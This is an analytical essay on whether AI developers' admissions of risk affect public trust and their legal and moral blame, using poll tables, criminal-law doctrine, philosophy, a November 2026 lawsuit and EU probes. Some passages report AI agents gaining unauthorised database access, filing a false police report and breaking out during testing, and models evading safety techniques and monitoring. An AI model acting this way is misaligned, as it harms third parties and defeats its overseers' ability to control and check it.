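Polls from the autumn differ on whether opinion of AI was improving or worsening. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 in September. But Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) recorded an improvement, from 42 per cent favourable and 51 unfavourable in September to 46 and 45 in the first days of October. Someone could pick Navigator's figures to argue that the companies' candour helped, or the Reuters/Ipsos figures to argue that it hurt, but both changes are small enough that chance may account for much of them.

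Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and President Trump's angry reply all came within about nine days, while the public was still learning about the Hugging Face attack. Even with daily polling, it would be hard to separate the effects of these events on trust. Random assignment, as in the laboratory studies of confession, would make that possible.

Surveys are also hard to compare because the gap between negative and positive views of AI varies with the wording of the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative views than positive ones in all of them. In a Pew survey that offered a middle answer, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer.

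### Companies that warn and companies that don't

Another approach is to compare developers. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) credits Amodei with the most detailed plans for a slowdown and notes that Altman supports pacing, while some other technology leaders objected to the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. If admissions and warnings damage trust, people should trust Anthropic less than Meta, whose chief executive complains about talk of doom.

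The table uses Morning Consult's figures for US adults in March and April 2026. The last column shows the change in net trust since April 2025.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust among those with an opinion | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% | +6.0 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% | +1.4 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% | −2.2 |
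| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% | −5.0 |
| xAI (Musk) | about 9% | 11% | 80% | about 45% | −5.5 |

In these surveys, frequent warnings about AI are not linked to either higher or lower trust. Amodei and Musk have both warned loudly for years, but people who know their companies view the two very differently. Meta lost almost as much trust as xAI, though it warned far less.

With only five companies, almost any pattern could be due to chance. The brands also have different reputations: Gemini has Google's, Meta AI has Facebook's, and xAI has Musk's. Scores also depend on whether the survey names the product or the company. Americans gave ChatGPT a net trust score of 18 points but gave OpenAI, which makes it, only 9. That nine-point gap is much bigger than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, which is about one point.

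Anthropic scores well among people who have an opinion of it, but they are barely a quarter of the public. They probably follow technology more closely than average, and some may have been reacting to what Anthropic did rather than what it said. In a question about AI in war, Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026) mentioned that Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had blacklisted the company. The refusal had visible negative consequences for Anthropic, which a warning usually doesn't have for a developer. Respondents from both parties volunteered praise, including a 62-year-old Democrat in Ohio who said, "I don't want an AI maker that will bow down to anybody."

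A survey of younger people suggests the opposite. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that in a CNBC and Generation Lab poll of Americans aged 18 to 34, more than three in four did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, compared with roughly 70 per cent for both Altman and Zuckerberg. But if nearly three-quarters of adults had no opinion of Anthropic in the spring, many of these young people probably had no settled view of its chief executive by August, and some may have said they didn't trust him simply because they didn't know who he was.

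A better comparison would track each company's score before and after one of them made an admission. It would still miss any effect shared by all the companies, and Amodei's warnings are about the whole industry. Suppose that after one of his essays, trust in Anthropic fell by four points and trust in every other developer fell by three. The estimated effect of the essay would be the one-point difference. But the essay might have caused all four points of the drop, by frightening people about AI in general, or none of it.

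Low trust doesn't stop people from using AI companies' products. Laughlin reports that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31 per cent in May 2024 to 49 per cent in April 2026.

### Differences between countries

Americans are unusually distrustful by world standards, although not uniquely so. Morning Consult measured net trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries:

| Country | Net trust in ChatGPT | Change, April 2025 to April 2026 |
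|---|---|---|
| India | 72.5 | +9.9 |
| Brazil | 55.5 | +8.2 |
| Germany | 21.8 | +4.5 |
| France | 19.9 | +4.7 |
| United States | 18.0 | −1.4 |
| United Kingdom | 11.2 | +4.6 |
| Australia | 6.7 | −6.5 |
| Canada | 3.0 | −3.1 |

Trust rose almost as much in Britain as in France, and it is about as low in Sweden and the Netherlands as in Britain. Both findings count against the idea that English-speaking countries have lost trust because they have heard more of American executives' warnings, which are published in English. The figures predate the statements of the summer and autumn, and they measure trust in a product that most people use for everyday tasks, so they are weak evidence of how far people believe its maker's warnings.

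After the September warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in Britain. People who believed the developers would likely worry more, so this increase doesn't show that trust in developers fell.

People in different countries also differ in how much they trust their governments to be able to regulate AI, as developers have asked them to. A KPMG study that Axios cited in 2023 found that 49 per cent of Americans and 45 per cent of Britons had confidence in their government's ability to do so, compared with 70 per cent of Indians and 86 per cent of Chinese respondents. Amodei and Altman have directed most of their requests for regulation to the US government, but such requests may seem more practical to people in China than to Americans.

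## Whether admitting a risk excuses or aggravates taking it

AI developers who warn about their own work are in a similar position to a bus driver who tells his passengers that the brakes are failing and keeps driving. He is more honest with them than a driver who keeps quiet, but after a crash he can't claim that he didn't know.

### Recklessness and negligence

Many American states base their definition of recklessness on the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under section 2.02, a person acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will cause a particular harm, and if disregarding it is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. A negligent person takes the same kind of risk but fails to notice it when he should.

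A driver who knows his brakes are faulty and drives anyway is reckless, while one who never had them inspected may be negligent. Criminal law usually treats the reckless driver as more blameworthy. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state law modelled on the Model Penal Code, calls negligence the least blameworthy of the Code's four guilty states of mind because the person acted inadvertently.

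The Code's rules can apply to corporations as well as people, but recklessness is not a crime by itself. A prosecutor must prove an offence such as manslaughter, which requires a death, or reckless endangerment, which requires only a risk of death or serious injury.

An admission helps to prove that a company took a risk "consciously". US courts generally let a plaintiff or prosecutor use a company's own statements against it, even if they did it no harm at the time. After Pachocki's essay, OpenAI would struggle to claim it didn't know its monitoring was becoming less reliable. A remark that AI in general might destroy humanity is weaker evidence, because the speaker may not have thought his own company's next model was dangerous.

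Under the Code, knowingly taking a large risk is reckless only if the risk is also "unjustifiable." The Code's Reporter, who led the drafting, gave the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that he knows will very likely kill the patient, but reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. That surgeon is not reckless. The Reporter admitted that no formula could settle which risks are justifiable, so a jury has to weigh the size of the risk against the purpose of the conduct and decide whether to condemn it.

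Anthropic sees itself as something like the surgeon. But the surgeon's patient is already in mortal danger and has normally agreed to the operation, and neither is true of most people an AI company might endanger.

Because recklessness, unlike negligence, requires knowing about the risk, a company might try to reduce its legal exposure by not finding out how dangerous its models are. Punishing negligence weakens that incentive. The Reporter defended punishing it because doing so gives people "an additional motive to take care before acting". If a developer ran no tests for deception while its competitors all did, a court could find that it should have known what those tests would show.

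### The moral argument

People can object to a developer's conduct without accusing it of a crime. They can argue that if a developer believes its work puts others in grave danger without their consent, it needs a strong justification to continue and must stop if it has none.

Some developers' leaders believe the danger is grave. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. That estimate covers AI as a whole, so he can consistently believe that Anthropic reduces the risk.

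A developer's belief that its AI is dangerous matters even if it is false. A man who points a revolver at a stranger and pulls the trigger, believing that one of its six chambers is loaded, does something terrible even if the gun is empty and the stranger was never in danger. Similarly, if AI turned out to be harmless, people could still blame a developer that thought it might kill them and went ahead without a good reason.

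The argument is weaker against a company whose leaders sincerely think the danger is small. This seems to reward complacency, but critics can still blame such a company for accepting a comfortable belief without checking it.

Somebody who uses Claude to fix a spreadsheet has not consented to its successors endangering his life, and billions of people don't use Claude at all. But drivers don't ask every pedestrian for permission either. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly qualifies, because most people benefit from cars, impose risks on one another, and can vote for the politicians who set speed limits.

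AI development fits Hansson's test less well. Developers impose far more risk on the public than the public imposes on them, and nobody has yet limited how much risk they may impose. It is also hard to claim that the public has tacitly agreed, since 64 per cent of Americans told AP-NORC in September that AI was developing too fast. A democratic law could supply some of the missing consent, but only from the citizens of the country that passed it.

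The benefits of AI might justify taking the risk. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases, so delaying it would mean more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI prevented every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths, or 0.75 per cent of the roughly 8 billion people alive. A worldwide delay of one year would therefore save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 percentage points. The calculation leaves out the suffering that AI might relieve, which counts against delay, and the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, which counts in favour of it.

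Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the risk is 10 per cent or more, that reduction would be many times larger than 0.75 percentage points. So by his own figures, the benefits of AI don't justify rejecting a delay that everyone would observe. He largely accepts this, since he has asked the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic therefore has to justify its current speed mainly by pointing to what other developers would do.

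### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He distinguished the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter from the excuse, often confused with it, that somebody else would do the same anyway.

To test whether a person's share in a harm can be too small to matter, Glover imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where each of a hundred villagers has a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. Each bandit eats one bowl, so he has plainly left one villager hungry. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers are exactly as hungry as before. Glover concluded that we should count a tiny share of a serious harm as a tiny share rather than as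 nothing. An engineer who is one of thousands working on a frontier model can't escape responsibility merely because his contribution is imperceptible.

The excuse that somebody else would do it is harder to dismiss, because refusing really might prevent nothing. Glover gave great weight to consequences, so he looked for side effects that the excuse leaves out. Refusing may encourage others to refuse, and taking part may make it easier for the next person to do the same. Acceleration is one such side effect, so a developer has to weigh it against the good of displacing a worse rival.

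A developer that says its rivals are more careless goes beyond Glover's excuse by claiming to make things better. This is a stronger defence if it is true, but the developer then owes the public evidence that it is safer.

Glover also discussed a principle from the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn: let the lie rule the world, but not through me. Someone who followed it strictly would resign from Anthropic even if a less careful researcher took the job. Glover would not treat the principle as an absolute rule, since a person could keep his own conscience clean while causing great harm to others. A milder version is still plausible, where taking part in something dangerous counts heavily against a person but a large enough benefit to others can outweigh it.

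### Dirty hands

A developer with a good justification for taking a risk may still owe something to the people it endangers. In *Political Action* (1973), the American philosopher Michael Walzer imagined a political leader who must decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel, who probably knows where his comrades have hidden bombs in apartment buildings. The leader believes that torture is wrong, but he gives the order to save the residents. Walzer thought that the leader could be right to give it and still be guilty of a moral wrong. A good leader would know this and would not pretend to be innocent. Ideally he would also face some penalty, but Walzer could not see who would impose it.

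Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution*. The company calls its strategy a reasonable bet but takes "full responsibility" for the results, which is more honest than assuming that a justified risk wrongs nobody. However, it does not offer to pay any penalty. A company that took Walzer seriously might ask for strict liability, which would make it pay for damage its models cause even if nobody could prove it was at fault. Amodei took a small step towards this in November, when he proposed that people could still sue companies that had complied with his new law.

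Walzer's leader has a better claim to act on other people's behalf than an AI executive does. Citizens elected the leader, and he did not plant the bombs. Nobody elected Amodei or Altman, and their companies are building the technology they warn about. Amodei also stands to become very rich if Anthropic succeeds, which makes it harder to believe he is acting only out of necessity.

### Whether candour changes the wrong

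If a bus driver's brakes are failing, telling the passengers makes his conduct less wrong if it gives them some control over the risk. When he tells them at a bus stop, they can get off, and those who stay have more or less accepted the risk. Passengers who hear it on a motorway at full speed know more than before but are in just as much danger.

People can't opt out of the risks of AI, but their governments can act on a warning if it is specific enough. A regulator can test Pachocki's account of how monitoring is failing, but not a remark that AI might end the world. A company can also take back some of the control that its candour has given people, as Anthropic did when it drafted a federal bill that would let the government block a model only in extreme cases.

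An admission that gives people no control mainly affects how much we should blame the company. A developer that knows its work is dangerous and says so is more blameworthy than one that honestly doesn't know, but less blameworthy than one that knows and hides it. Hiding the danger is a further wrong because it stops people from defending themselves. Every frontier developer has now heard the arguments about catastrophe, so few could plausibly claim not to know. It is therefore usually fairer to compare a company that admits the danger with one that hides it.

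### The lawsuit of 12 November

On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits reject the claim that the technology is coming anyway, writing that "No other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable.

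In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs quote alarming statements by the companies' leaders and comment, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Some of the quotations are weak evidence about the companies' present conduct. Altman's remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015, before OpenAI existed, and Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. Amodei's estimate of 25 per cent is for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. The recent incidents the plaintiffs list help their case more, because they show AI agents already causing trouble. In one, an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and in another, an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

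Meta is also a defendant, although Zuckerberg has said less about the risks than his competitors and has complained about other companies' talk of doom. The plaintiffs could quote him in their introduction only as saying that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including whether humanity can keep control of it.

The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they name five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. Plaintiffs under this law don't usually have to prove what a company knew, so the executives' statements matter more as evidence that the danger is real than as evidence of recklessness.

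The nonprofits face serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about, although California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation may qualify if it had to divert resources to respond. A judge may also hesitate to freeze an industry that elected legislators have chosen to regulate lightly. The day after the filing, no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had responded.

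The companies had already faced the opposite complaint. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), published nine days after Amodei's September essay, describes an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI down, which could harm paying subscribers. A developer that says the industry is moving too fast can therefore be sued both for carrying on and for proposing to slow down with its rivals, so its lawyers may well prefer it to say nothing.

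### The European investigations

European officials began their questioning of OpenAI and Anthropic with incidents that both companies had disclosed. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report from October, says that the EU's AI Office demanded more information after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

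Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If its sales stayed at that level for a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

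The Commission may not be able to impose any fine, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and both companies' agents broke out during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the law reaches that far.

If the Commission fines the companies, it will be punishing them for managing risk badly. But Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, might never have come under suspicion if it had kept quiet. A developer that discovers an incident next year that outsiders don't know about will probably study what happened to Anthropic before deciding whether to disclose it.

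### Risk statements in Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors what could go wrong. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing of 26 October, against 38 pages out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. It also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline".

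These statements can protect Anthropic, because an investor who has read that the product might cause a catastrophe can hardly claim later that the company promised it was safe. US law protects forecasts that come with meaningful cautionary statements, but the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* excludes initial public offerings from this protection. Judges had already developed a similar rule, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled that this older rule still exists. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* describes a court applying the rule to statements made in connection with a public offering, including one the company had labelled a risk factor.

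The protection may not cover a company that describes a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Facebook had told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it knew that they already had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, decided that investors had made an adequate case that this statement was misleading (Justia, *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc*, 2023). The Supreme Court later dismissed Facebook's appeal and left the decision in place, although other courts take different views, according to Kocinski's *Navigating Risk Factor Disclosures* (2025). Anthropic could face a similar problem over the word "may" if its researchers had already found that they were getting worse at measuring alignment. The decision therefore gives companies in California a reason to disclose actual incidents as well as general risks.

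Because these statements are legally required, they provide little evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot" in the filing and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors. Mowshowitz also noted that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, the process that Amodei wants to slow down. A jury deciding whether a risk was justifiable could find this commercial reason for taking it relevant.

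The prospectus protects Anthropic only against claims by its investors, and other people can use it as evidence. In an amended version on 10 November, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Two days later, the nonprofits quoted that warning in their lawsuit.

### Whether punishing admissions produces silence

A company deciding whether to report an incident will compare the penalty for reporting it with the chance of getting caught hiding it. Suppose outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of discovering the incident, and the fine is €20 million if the company reports it and €100 million if the company hides it and is caught. Hiding it costs €10 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would keep quiet. The regulator could change this by raising the fine for concealment above €200 million or lowering the fine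 for reported incidents below €10 million. Embedded evaluators would also help, because they make discovery more likely.

There is some evidence that candour attracts lawsuits. Badawi and Baker (2026) used a language model to sort the sentences in 17,276 annual reports into facts and opinions. Companies that put more factual language into their risk factors were more likely to be sued in the following years, although their shares also did unusually well in the weeks after the change. They may have been sued more partly because companies with real problems have more facts to report.

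Aviation has dealt with this by protecting people who report mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their approach instructions, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

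The US government then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began work in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally cannot use a report against the person who made it. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets other conditions. These protections do not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

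A similar system could work well for mistakes like Google's accidental training penalty, which harmed nobody outside the company and which other developers could learn from. It would not protect a developer that trained a model it considered too dangerous, because that would be deliberate. Reports would also be hard to keep anonymous, because with so few frontier developers, readers could often guess which one had made a report.

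Medicine offers better evidence on what happens to institutions that admit their mistakes. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors, apologising, and offering compensation when it found itself at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared claims before and after the programme was fully running:

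| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits or stays | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits or stays | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | −30% |

Total liability costs fell by about 59 per cent. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years, so the programme may not have caused the whole drop. But the results make it hard to argue that admitting mistakes necessarily leads to ruinous litigation.

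Protecting the words of an apology seems to achieve much less. By 2019, 39 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi, 2019) examined eight years of claims against 90 per cent of the country's doctors in one specialty. For doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, the laws made lawsuits more likely and raised the average payment. For surgeons, they made no substantial difference. One plausible explanation is that patients learn from an apology about errors they would otherwise have missed, and that surgical errors are usually easier to notice.

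The two studies suggest that a law keeping developers' admissions out of court might do little to encourage such admissions. A secret break-in resembles the hidden medical error, because the victim may not sue until the company reveals it. Michigan's hospitals apologised, investigated what had happened and offered to pay. A developer could do the same for an organisation that its agents had attacked.

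No developer could make that offer to the victims of a catastrophe. If a court valued each life at $10 million, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion, more than five times Anthropic's market value of about $1.8 trillion at the end of November. The threat of damages can't fully deter a company from taking a risk that large, so governments that want to prevent it have to act on the company's admissions beforehand.
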